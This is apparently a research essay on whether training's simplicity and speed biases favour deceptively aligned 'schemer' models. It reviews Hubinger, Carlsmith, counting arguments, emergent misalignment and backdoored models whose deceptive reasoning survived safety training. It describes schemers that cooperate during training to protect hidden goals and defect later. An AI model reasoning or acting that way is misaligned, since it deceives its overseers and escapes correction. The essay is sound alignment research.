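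This isn't evidence against a simplicity bias, though. The word-matching rule is the shorter one. A run that scored 0% applied it to every swapped pair, and even the best run got a third of these pairs wrong. A training process biased towards short rules, but with a lot of chance in each run, could produce this pattern. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that are equally attractive to a learner with weak biases, and that reducing the variation may require stronger biases.

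Some variation between runs is only an effect of small test sets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The paper estimates that without the variation due to the particular test examples, these figures would be 0.21 and 2.08. Almost all the differences between the smaller models would disappear on a large enough test set, but most of those between the larger models would remain, so we can't assume that path dependence falls as models grow.

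### Repeating the pretraining

In both experiments, every fine-tuning run of a given model started from the same pretrained weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined how much pretraining itself varies by comparing ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run started from different initial weights and trained on the same text in a different order.

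Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs differed noticeably from the rest. Both were models with 410 million parameters, and both had spikes in their loss during training. The models also went through the same phases at about the same times, and their internal representations of grammar and meaning developed similarly.

Their individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 after around 1,000 steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. On questions with four equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

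Small models often have to guess, and two models that guess differently may have learned the same rules. The study also has no test like McCoy's swapped sentences, where each answer shows which rule a model follows. Still, the results suggest that π0 depends partly on chance. Suppose one pretraining run gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Fine-tuning to the optimum would preserve odds of 9 to 1 in the first case and 4 to 1 in the second. The whole process would therefore be path dependent even if the fine-tuning stage was not.

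### Bias stored in the starting weights

Much of the earlier evidence for a simplicity bias came from networks with random weights. Fine-tuning starts from a single set of pretrained weights, so this evidence may be of little use for predicting which functions fine-tuning can easily reach.

In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a network's bias can come from its initial weights. They used meta-learning, which trains the initial weights so that a network can quickly learn new tasks from some family. After they did this for 430 models, differences in performance between architectures shrank considerably or disappeared. Biases that researchers usually attribute to an architecture can therefore come from the initial weights instead.

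The effect was limited, since the networks generalized poorly on problems far from those used in meta-learning, whatever their architecture. The experiment shows what starting weights can do, but pretraining on text is a different procedure and may not have the same effect. Still, the result weakens the case for inferring a fine-tuned model's bias from the bias of its architecture.

### Why harmful training spreads

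Emergent misalignment is an example of such a bias in large language models. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code or giving risky financial advice, may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. At least two solutions fit the training data, "be harmful in this domain" and "be harmful generally", and training tends to find the general one.

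Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and co-authors (2025 and 2026) asked why. They first showed that the narrow solution exists by adding a KL penalty for changes in the model's behaviour outside the harmful domain, which produced models that misbehaved only within it. They then found that the general solution was more efficient, meaning that it fit the training data better for a given size of change to the model. It was also more stable, losing less performance when they perturbed the learned change, and it had a larger effect on the model's predictions on pretraining text. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarize the first two results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by saying that the general solution is much easier to achieve.

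| Measurement | Closest notion of simplicity |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | A small norm, measured from the pretrained weights rather than from zero |
| Stability under perturbation | A large volume of nearby weights that work, as with a low learning coefficient |
| Influence on pretraining text | None directly; it tracks how much use the pretrained model makes of the same feature |

None of these is description length, but the general rule probably also has the shorter description, since it leaves out the restriction to one domain. A simplicity prior therefore predicts the same outcome. Emergent misalignment is consistent with that prior but doesn't favor it over the other explanations.

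Pretraining could produce the efficiency advantage on its own. Suppose a pretrained network has an internal signal of strength 2 for "harmful advice" and one of strength 1 for "harmful advice about money", and both are active on every training example. Gradient descent changes the weight on each signal in proportion to its strength, so the first weight grows twice as fast. Since its signal is also twice as strong, it contributes four times as much to the output. The general signal then accounts for 80% of the learned behaviour, and it remains active on questions about medicine. If pretraining had made the narrow signal the stronger one, the same optimizer would mostly have learned the narrow rule, even though the descriptions of the two rules would not have changed.

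### Can another schedule avoid it?

If emergent misalignment depended on an accident of training, a different learning-rate schedule (the plan for how step sizes change) might produce a model that fits the harmful data equally well without becoming misaligned elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the step size, which can move a network from one minimum to another. None gave clearly better behaviour outside financial advice at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more broadly misaligned it became.

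This is fairly good evidence that the outcome isn't sensitive to such details, at least for one model and one dataset. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the runs all reached the same minimum or several minima that share the problem. The difference hardly matters for predicting behaviour, but a claim that training always finds one simplest model requires that the runs all reached the same minimum.

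They also found that the pretrained model partly predicted how the misaligned model would behave. On two large sets of questions, the harmlessness scores of the pretrained and misaligned models had an average correlation of about 0.3. The networks' internal activity on a question before the harmful fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in scores afterwards. The fine-tuning data also mattered, since different narrow datasets did not make models misbehave on the same questions.

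*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the prior directly in small models trained on artificial data. The models saw two variants of each task in pretraining, then learned the "aligned" variant, and finally learned the "misaligned" variant of one task in one domain. The share of misaligned examples in the pretraining data ranged from 32.5% to 100%. For an easy task, this share had little effect on how far the misaligned behaviour spread to other domains. For a hard task, the effect in other domains rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37 of the effect in the trained domain. The paper suggests that a model relies on representations from pretraining when a behaviour is hard to learn.

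### Characters learned in pretraining

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a broader account of what pretraining contributes. To predict text, a language model has to learn to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and science-fiction robots. On their account, later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

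This explains emergent misalignment as an inference about the Assistant's character. Suppose the model's initial odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is conscientious rather than malicious, and that a malicious character is 50 times as likely as a conscientious one to slip a security flaw into some code. After one such example, the odds fall to about 2 to 1. After two, they are about 25 to 1 in favour of malice. A malicious character would also behave badly outside programming.

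If the explanation is right, changing the request should change what the model learns from the same code. When the user asks for insecure code, a conscientious assistant might write it too, so the example is no longer evidence of malice. Researchers call training with such requests inoculation prompting, and it does prevent the broad misalignment. A preference for short descriptions doesn't obviously predict this result. "Always be harmful" still fits the examples and is just as short, although a defender could say that "do what the user asks" is now a short rule that also fits.

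The persona account also suggests a different source for a schemer's goals. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. They consider it extremely unlikely that Claude's later training encouraged this goal. The opening words led the model to supply a secret goal, so the example is not evidence that it had one. But the goal it supplied is familiar from stories, whereas in Hubinger's argument any simple long-term goal would suffice.

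Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the network only simulates the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network is itself an agent that plays the Assistant to achieve some further goal. Such a network would be a kind of schemer that a prior over characters doesn't cover, and a simplicity prior over goals could still matter.

### Selection by reward, and what it leaves undecided

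*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* puts more weight on reward. In its model, a motivation gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Three kinds of motivation do this about as well as possible: seeking reward itself or something closely tied to being selected, scheming, and a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce highly rewarded behaviour. The motivations developers intended do less well if the reward is flawed, because an honest model will sometimes pass up reward that a less scrupulous one would take.

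Several motivations are about equally fit, so which one the model ends up with depends on its implicit priors. These priors favour different motivations, and Mallen and Shlegeris don't assign weights to them. Simplicity here means the number of parameters that represent a motivation, not the length of a program. It may favour schemers and reward-seekers, because goals that work in every context could need fewer parameters than a patchwork. There are also many possible long-term goals, which favours schemers over reward-seekers. Speed favours reward-seekers over schemers, because reward-seekers don't have to work out why reward is useful, and it may favour a patchwork over both. Intended motivations might have a high prior because developers describe them at length and the pretrained model understands them well.

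Mallen and Shlegeris expect pretraining to have less influence as developers use more reinforcement learning, and they note that selection eventually overrides some priors but not others. The KL formula helps show when this should happen. As β falls, differences in reward come to outweigh the pretrained odds. The optimum still keeps the pretrained odds between behaviours that earn exactly the same reward, however small β becomes. If an aligned goal and a scheming goal earned equal reward throughout training, and if the formula carried over to goals, more training of the same kind would not erase a pretrained preference for either.

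The behavioral selection model is less useful if early events in training have lasting effects. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of an AI that developers catch using a particular trick to gain reward and penalize a few times early in training. The AI never tries the trick again, even though a subtler version would have earned more reward. They consider this sort of path dependence somewhat plausible. A later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model also leaves out how an AI's own reflection could change its motivations after training has selected them.

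## Aligned and deceptive goals: how large the simplicity advantage is

Mallen and Shlegeris count simplicity as one of several priors that can favor one motivation over another when both earn equal reward, and they don't specify how much weight it has. Hubinger's argument from low path dependence relies almost entirely on simplicity, because the deceptive model's only advantage is a shorter goal. The size of that advantage depends on how much shorter the goal is and how strongly training favors shorter goals.

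### Three meanings of "simple"

Carlsmith finds that discussions of schemers and simplicity are "often problematically vague", and separates three things that people mean by the word.

Hubinger usually uses "simplicity" to mean description length. To measure it, someone would work out which algorithm a network runs and rewrite that algorithm in a language such as Python. The program has to be fairly abstract, because one that merely listed the network's weights would be about as long for a simple algorithm as for a complicated one.

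Simplicity can also mean the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers this measure because it doesn't require choosing a programming language and because the network has a limited number of parameters. A network that stores its goal in fewer parameters has more left for tasks that are rewarded.

In a third, trivial sense, "simpler" means "more probable". Suppose one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer, and half the residents are men. "The murderer is a man" starts with a probability of 50%, while "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" starts with a much lower one. If someone calls the first hypothesis simpler because it needs less evidence, then "simple hypotheses are more likely" is true by definition. Occam's razor, however, is a substantive claim about hypotheses that are simple by some independent standard.

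The trivial sense of simplicity causes confusion when people talk about schemers as a class. A model may be likely to have some long-term goal because there are so many such goals, but it doesn't follow that any particular one, such as maximizing the number of stamps, has a shorter description than helpfulness. Carlsmith suspects that some people who call schemers' goals simple mean only that there are many of them.

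### A million parameters, or fifty

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by not having a complicated goal like honesty. The estimate starts from the fact that large language models already represent many human concepts. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes at most about a million parameters on average. If the simplest schemer's goal took a single parameter, the schemer would save at most 999,999, or about a millionth of the model's capacity.

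Even this overstates the simplicity advantage, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to imitate what its developers want. The relevant quantity is therefore the number of extra parameters needed to use a concept as a goal once the world model contains it. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of things that are imperfect and impermanent. Wabi-sabi may be the more complicated concept, but for somebody who already understands both, it isn't obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

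Hubinger describes such a goal as a pointer, an instruction that amounts to "pursue that", where "that" refers to something in the world model. Some pointers could be longer than others. In a toy example that Carlsmith credits to Daniel Kokotajlo, the model keeps its concepts in a numbered database. If the developers' objective is at location 12,634, its address takes 14 binary digits. If some long-term goal is among the first 100 entries, its address takes at most seven. A schemer can have whichever long-term goal has the shortest address, while an aligned model has to use the address of the developers' objective.

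The number of concepts limits this advantage. If there are 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, a 50-bit address is enough to identify each one, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If the aligned goal has a pointer of average length and each bit takes one parameter, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that a more complicated training objective makes the aligned models longer to describe while the schemer's goal stays the same length, so simplicity should eventually favor deception. The estimate above limits this claim. If goals are pointers, their length depends on how many concepts the model has to choose from, and even a complicated concept can have a short pointer.

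Carlsmith also doubts that the goal is the only difference between a schemer and an aligned model. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful and when to stop cooperating. Hubinger counts this reasoning as extra computation, but it might also need extra parameters. If it needed more than 50, the schemer would no longer be the simpler model.

### What fifty bits are worth

Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small. Whether a 50-parameter difference is small depends on how training selects models.

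One possibility is that simplicity matters only because spare parameters help the model earn reward. In that case, if doubling a model's size lowers its loss by 5%, adding 50 parameters to a trillion-parameter model lowers the loss by less than one part in a hundred billion. Noise from the choice of training examples would be far larger than that difference.

The 50-bit advantage goes from irrelevant to almost decisive if training follows the simplicity prior. Probabilities are then proportional to 2^-K, so the advantage gives odds of 2^50, or about 10^15 to 1.

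| How training responds to description length | Odds in favour of a goal that is 50 bits shorter |
|---|---|
| Only through the reward earned by spare parameters | About even |
| Probability proportional to 2^(-K/50) | 2 to 1 |
| Probability proportional to 2^-K | About 10^15 to 1 |
| Training always finds the shortest description | Certainty |

All four rows are compatible with low path dependence. Hubinger's shortcut of comparing the simplest member of each class fits the 2^-K row. Carlsmith interprets Hubinger's talk that way but does not assume that the rule holds.

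Hubinger's argument from generalization could help to choose between the rows, but Carlsmith points out in a footnote that it applies less readily to goals. If real-world patterns are simple, a learner that prefers simple hypotheses will tend to find the true ones. Unless some form of moral realism is correct, there are no true goals for a model to find, so a preference for simple goals would not bring this benefit. The same preference might still carry over to goals in training, much as a person might prefer a simple morality without thinking that any morality is true, but the success of simple theories in physics is only indirect evidence for this.

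The 50 bits also depend on the language. At eight bits per character, 50 bits of Python are about six characters. If one language has a one-character command for "what the developers want" and another needs eight characters for the same command, the aligned goal is 56 bits shorter in the first. A change of language can therefore reverse a 50-bit advantage. The constants in the coding theorem, discussed earlier, can also easily exceed 50 bits.

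A defender can reply that the description language isn't arbitrary, because the network's architecture and weights determine which concepts can be described briefly. This is a good reply, but it means that somebody would have to measure description lengths in the network itself. In a pretrained language model, a helpful assistant might have one of the shortest descriptions.

### Hydrogen and gold coins

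A strong simplicity bias makes an unusual prediction about what schemers would want. Suppose that training selects very hard for simple goals and that its path makes no difference. Carlsmith argues that it should then produce a schemer with the simplest long-term goal there is, whether or not that goal had anything to do with training. If the simplest goal happened to be maximizing hydrogen, the model would want hydrogen, even if its training had been about gold coins and had never made hydrogen important. (Carlsmith doesn't claim that hydrogen is the simplest goal, and offers it only as an illustration.)

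Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, partly because he doubts that the path of training can be ignored. Most stories about schemers give them goals connected in some way to what they were trained on, such as acquiring gold things for all time. In the high path dependence half of Hubinger's talk, this connection exists because the schemer's goal grows out of a rough substitute that the model learned early on, but the low path dependence half has no such explanation.

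The 2^-K rule weakens the prediction slightly. Suppose the hydrogen goal takes 30 bits and 1,024 other long-term goals take 40 bits each. Each of the others is 1,024 times less likely than the hydrogen goal, so together they are exactly as likely as it is. A developer should then expect a very simple goal but couldn't predict which one. The goal would still usually be unrelated to the training tasks.

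Training may make some goals simpler for a model. If a model has spent its whole training collecting gold coins, gold may be easier for it to represent, or to turn into a goal, than hydrogen. But Carlsmith notes that the developers' objective and the reward are also prominent throughout training, so they would become simpler too. Using familiarity to explain why schemers' goals are simple therefore also narrows their simplicity advantage over aligned goals.

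A model that begins to scheme before its goal is as simple as possible faces a further difficulty. Schemers behave well in training partly to protect their goals from change. If training will keep simplifying the goal anyway, good behaviour won't protect it, and the model loses its reason to scheme. Hubinger replied to Carlsmith that the model could instead reason that it might be the one the inductive bias favours, and that it should behave well in case it is, because only a model that also does well in training can be selected. Carlsmith answered that a model able to see that its goal isn't the simplest would know that it isn't the favoured one.

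### Counting schemers, and counting networks that memorize

Hubinger's talk also supports the simplicity comparison by counting possible models. It counts one internally aligned model (a "Christ"), several corrigibly aligned ones ("Luthers") and a great many deceptively aligned ones ("Pascals"). Carlsmith calls the direct inference from "there are more possible schemers" to "training probably selects a schemer" the strict counting argument, and doesn't endorse it. The argument works only if training is about equally likely to select each individual model. Similarly, if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a visitor who knows nothing about Bob's tastes might guess that he ate Chinese food, but that guess could be wrong because Bob may prefer Mexican food.

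Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still earn high reward, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think training avoids them. Carlsmith admits this version is informal and unprincipled.

Training may also overcome a large numerical advantage for schemers' goals more easily than it seems. Suppose there are 2^100 schemers' goals for every other goal that does well in training. Carlsmith observes that if each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel the difference, and a large training run may have more than a million. However, a step can favour a non-schemer only if something in the loss or the inductive bias does, so extra steps don't help to select between two models that behave identically on the data and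 have no other relevant difference. Carlsmith's main candidate for such a difference is the extra computation that scheming requires.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the hazy version as well as the strict one. They construct a parallel argument for a conclusion known to be false, that training should produce networks that memorize their training data instead of generalizing. The argument is that a network that generalizes has to give the right answers on new inputs, while one that has only memorized can do almost anything on them, so there are far more ways to memorize than to generalize.

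Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, but the training set contains only 992 pairs. More than 10^430,000,000 functions fit those pairs perfectly, and the share that gets even half of the other sums right is too small for ordinary software to calculate. Trained networks still generalize, and larger networks, which can represent more of the bad functions, usually generalize better than smaller ones.

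Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and co-authors in which ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% test accuracy. Many other networks close to the training path in weight space fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%.

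Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide the possibilities. A die lands on each face a sixth of the time because people make dice that way. If we applied the rule to the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect it to balance on an edge or a corner nearly every time.

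Belrose and Pope also question whether a model has a separate place for its goal. Under what they call goal realism, an AI contains a goal and a general engine for achieving it, and somebody could replace the goal without changing the engine. They think training is more likely to produce a collection of habits suited to particular situations, which people may or may not summarize as a goal. If they are right, there are no interchangeable goals to count. This would also undermine the comparison of goal lengths, because Hubinger's formula adds up a world model, an optimizer and a goal as separate parts. Hubinger says that real models will probably be messier than the formula but expects the conclusions to carry over.

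### Goals, programs and weights

Hubinger replied that the parody counts functions, when a sound argument should count the programs or weight settings that implement them, which Hubinger calls parameterizations. Hubinger gave the example of data points on a straight line. The parody assumes there is only one way to learn the line and a vast number of ways to memorize the points. But many programs also implement the line, since a programmer can add any number of useless comments to the shortest one.

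Bushnaq illustrates this with 1,000-bit programs. If the line needs only 100 bits, 2^900 programs produce it. Memorizing the points takes 600 bits, and the other 400 can specify any behavior elsewhere, so only 2^400 programs memorize them. Programs that produce the line therefore outnumber those that memorize the points by 2^500 to 1. An argument based on counting programs predicts that a learner will generalize, so the parody does not refute it.

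In a later discussion beneath *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a commenter described counting and simplicity as two ways of stating the same fact. "The goal is helpfulness" is a longer string than "The goal is". If a program stops after "is", whatever random bits come next can serve as its goal, so the shorter specification allows many possible goals.

This works for bit strings, but it relies on the trivial kind of simplicity that Carlsmith warned about. Suppose a goal fills 60 bits, half of all 60-bit strings encode some long-term goal, and helpfulness fixes 50 bits and leaves ten free. Then 2^59 strings produce schemers and 2^10 produce a helpful model, a ratio of 2^49 to 1. But a typical schemer's goal in this example needs all 60 bits, so it is more complicated than the helpful model's goal, and schemers are favored only because more strings produce them. For Hubinger's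 other comparison, between the shortest goals in each class, to favor schemers, there would have to be a schemer's goal that is itself short.

The example also assumes that random bits in the right place will function as a goal. In a neural network, random weights mostly produce nothing useful, and the network has to pursue its goal competently enough to do well in training.

Alex Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, accepts that counting weight settings is more appropriate than counting functions, but objects that nobody has done it. Doing it would require estimating how much of the weight space leads to scheming and how much doesn't, allowing for symmetries by which different weights give the same behaviour. Turner also doubts that the talk was about weight settings, since its claim that there is only one Christ can't be true of them. Hubinger answered that the talk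 was a high-level presentation and that the arguments had always concerned parameterizations.

In the same exchange, Belrose suggested that Hubinger do the count using Gaussian processes, the statistical models that Mingard and colleagues used to estimate the volumes of functions. Hubinger liked this sort of argument but said it is very hard to connect such low-level properties with something like deception. So the two sides agree on what to count, but neither has a numerical estimate.

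Turner then says that the probability of scheming "plummets" without the counting argument. Commenters on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* asked why the probability should have been low to begin with. If nobody knows the relevant volumes, refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that training avoids it. One commenter who agreed that scheming was unlikely put the chance at about 5%, compared with the 0.1% or less that Belrose and Pope give for future AI systems. Turner's claim is also narrower than theirs, because it covers only pretraining followed by light training on human feedback. When a commenter asked about very long reinforcement learning on real outcomes, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea.

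Belrose and Pope offer some evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. Networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallow networks, which might struggle with long chains of reasoning. These points concern the biases of training itself, so they are more useful than a counting argument. But a schemer could follow one short rule throughout and still change its behaviour abruptly, as a short program for parity does. A bias towards smooth functions can therefore work against schemers even when a bias towards short programs favours them.

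The sharpest disagreement is over code length. Belrose and Pope write that if a language gives short codes to likely hypotheses, simplicity is "simply another word for likelihood", and nobody can use an intuitive sense of simplicity to work out what is likely. In a separate comment, Belrose said that Solomonoff's prior was not the kind of simplicity the essay referred to, and that researchers were still studying the sense in which networks favour "simple" functions.

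Carlsmith replied to the essay with a different point, that networks' failure to memorize is evidence that training prefers some kinds of model over others, and a preference for simple functions is a leading explanation. The parody's case against counting all models as equally likely therefore relies on a bias that might itself favour schemers. Determining whether it does requires specifying which kind of simplicity training prefers.

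Hubinger also cited experiments in which researchers trained models to reason deceptively and to misbehave when shown a trigger. In the larger models, later safety training did not remove the deceptive reasoning. Hubinger took this as strong evidence that training doesn't naturally eliminate such reasoning. Turner objected that the researchers had trained the behaviour in directly, and that deception that a model develops in pursuit of some other goal might respond differently to safety training. The experiments are evidence about whether deception lasts, but only weak evidence about whether training would select it in the first place.

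In May 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong returned to the dispute using Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle about the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. The post argues that "a random goal", like "a random chord", has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the procedure for choosing it, because describing a complicated network by its goal alone can distort the proportions, as a flat map distorts the relative size of Greenland.

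The earlier example with 20-bit codes has the same feature, since the odds between A and B depend on what we count.

A commenter objected that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any reasonable space, so the choice of space hardly matters. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and compared it to DNA. Most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce one without legs, yet many animals evolved legs. Still, the author accepted that counting provides some evidence, and that random weights in a large transformer are a more reasonable starting point than random goals. This seems right, because counting gives some evidence about where training starts, but less about where it ends if much selection follows.

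### Can an aligned goal be just as short?

Robert Kirk objected that an aligned goal could be just as short. The aligned model could have "do what the training process rewards" as its goal and, like the schemer, work out the details each time it acts. Kirk saw no reason for this goal to be more complicated than a goal about gold coins or paperclips.

One reason, given in Hubinger's talk, is that a short pointer may refer to the wrong thing. A duckling finds its mother by following the first thing it sees after hatching. This rule is very short, but it fails if the duckling sees a human first. "The reward" is similarly ambiguous. It might mean the output of a formula, the state of certain transistors or what the developers were trying to encourage. Varied training would eventually include cases where these differ, and an aligned model would need a pointer that is right in all of them. A schemer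 corrects itself automatically because it always has a reason to do whatever it believes training favours.

This gives the schemer an advantage, though perhaps a small one. Choosing the right referent from 1,000 similar candidates takes about ten bits if the model already has a concept of each.

Hubinger's fuller answer is that the model would not have such concepts. If only simplicity matters, the world model should also be extremely simple, perhaps no more than the laws of physics. The model would work out everything else while running, including that people exist and what they want. It would then have no stored concept of the developers' objective that a short pointer could refer to. An aligned model would have to specify the objective in full, while a schemer would need only some simple goal and the ability to reason that cooperation serves it. Kirk later reported being persuaded by this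 argument in conversation.

The answer is consistent, but it assumes a different kind of model from the one Carlsmith's estimates describe. Those estimates assume a network that already has thousands or even trillions of concepts. Language models are much closer to that kind of network, since they learn from human text and seem to represent ideas such as honesty directly. A model that stored only physics would not have a concept of paperclips or gold coins either, so its simplest goal might involve something like hydrogen.

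It would also be impossibly slow, because to predict what a developer wants, it would have to derive human beings from physics each time it answered a question. Networks store useful concepts because they have a limited amount of computation for each answer. Once a model stores human concepts for this reason, Kirk's short pointer is available again. The argument that persuaded Kirk therefore depends on ignoring speed, which Hubinger's own analysis soon takes into account.

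### The extra steps in a schemer's reasoning

After simplicity, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares the three classes by speed, meaning how much computation a model needs to produce an answer. An internally aligned model can act on its goal directly. A corrigibly aligned model has to find out what its pointer refers to, which takes a little longer. Before a deceptive model can begin the task, it has to reason that it wants gold coins, that it can get more of them later by cooperating now, and that cooperating means doing what the developers want.

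A speed bias therefore counts against deception, even without path dependence. If a training recipe favoured fast models strongly enough, every run could end in the same aligned model, so low path dependence is compatible with that result as well as with Hubinger's.

The outcome depends on how training weighs speed against length. Suppose a schemer is 50 bits shorter than an aligned model but needs 10% more computation. If each doubling of computation adds a one-bit penalty, the schemer's penalty is only about 0.14 bits and it remains far ahead. If each additional 0.1% of computation adds a one-bit penalty, the schemer's penalty is 100 bits and the aligned model is ahead by 50.

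Hubinger sees some hope in favoring faster algorithms but doubts that it will be enough. A model's size usually sets an upper limit on its computation, and training doesn't reward models for staying further below that limit. Developers also keep raising the limit because larger models perform better. According to Hubinger, larger models perform better because the extra computation lets them find simpler algorithms that take longer to run.

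Hubinger's main evidence is the translation experiment described earlier, in which the models barely large enough to fit the training data had the worst test results. As the models grow, their error on new text falls, rises to a peak at about that size, and then falls again, a pattern researchers call double descent.

This is good evidence against choosing the smallest network that fits, but less clearly evidence against a speed bias in particular. The smallest network also has the fewest parameters, so it is the simplest by Carlsmith's preferred measure. If double descent discredits a speed bias, it also discredits a bias towards few parameters, which is the kind of simplicity that the estimates of a million and 50 are about. Hubinger can avoid this problem by defining simplicity as code length, but nobody measured the code length of the translation models' algorithms.

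The experiment also varied the models' width, but a schemer's extra work consists of additional sequential steps of reasoning. A narrow network does less at each step but can still take as many steps. We therefore can't infer from the result how well a network would generalize if training penalized long chains of reasoning.

Hubinger argues that double descent occurs because enlarging a network makes new models available in a different order from the one in which training favors them. This explanation is testable. If researchers could make models available in order of simplicity instead, the peak in test error should disappear, and the first model to fit the data should also generalize best.

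A developer could also penalize the average computation per answer rather than the maximum. Hubinger suggests that rewarding a model for keeping its written reasoning as short as possible might do this. On easy inputs, the model would have no reason to take the extra steps that deception requires. On hard inputs that need a lot of reasoning anyway, deception might still be the easiest way to get a good result, so the model could be deceptive on only some inputs. Hubinger does not claim that such a bias would generalize well.

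### Ten bits or ten thousand

Hubinger describes the net effect of these biases by saying that developers are "some number of bits underwater". Aligned models exist in the space of possible models, but training is biased toward deceptive ones, and developers have to select strongly enough in the other direction to compensate. Ten bits would be fairly good news, because the odds against an aligned model would be 1,024 to 1, and Hubinger thinks that something like ensembling, which combines several models, might overcome them. With 10,000 bits, the odds would be about 10^3,010 to 1, and developers might have to redesign training completely. Hubinger thinks the true figure is unclear.

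Even a ten-bit advantage could be hard to overcome if developers can't tell which models are aligned. If each training run is an independent draw at those odds, about one run in a thousand would produce an aligned model. The schemers would pass every behavioural test too, so developers would need a way to look inside the models to find the aligned one. If every run instead ends in the same model, repeating the run won't help, and developers have to change how they train it.

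The answer to Kirk's question largely determines which figure is closer to the truth. If an aligned goal can point to a concept that the model already has, Carlsmith's estimate suggests a gap of at most about 50 bits, before any correction for speed. If the aligned model has to spell out the developers' objective from scratch, 10,000 bits (about 200 words of English at eight bits per character) might be too low.
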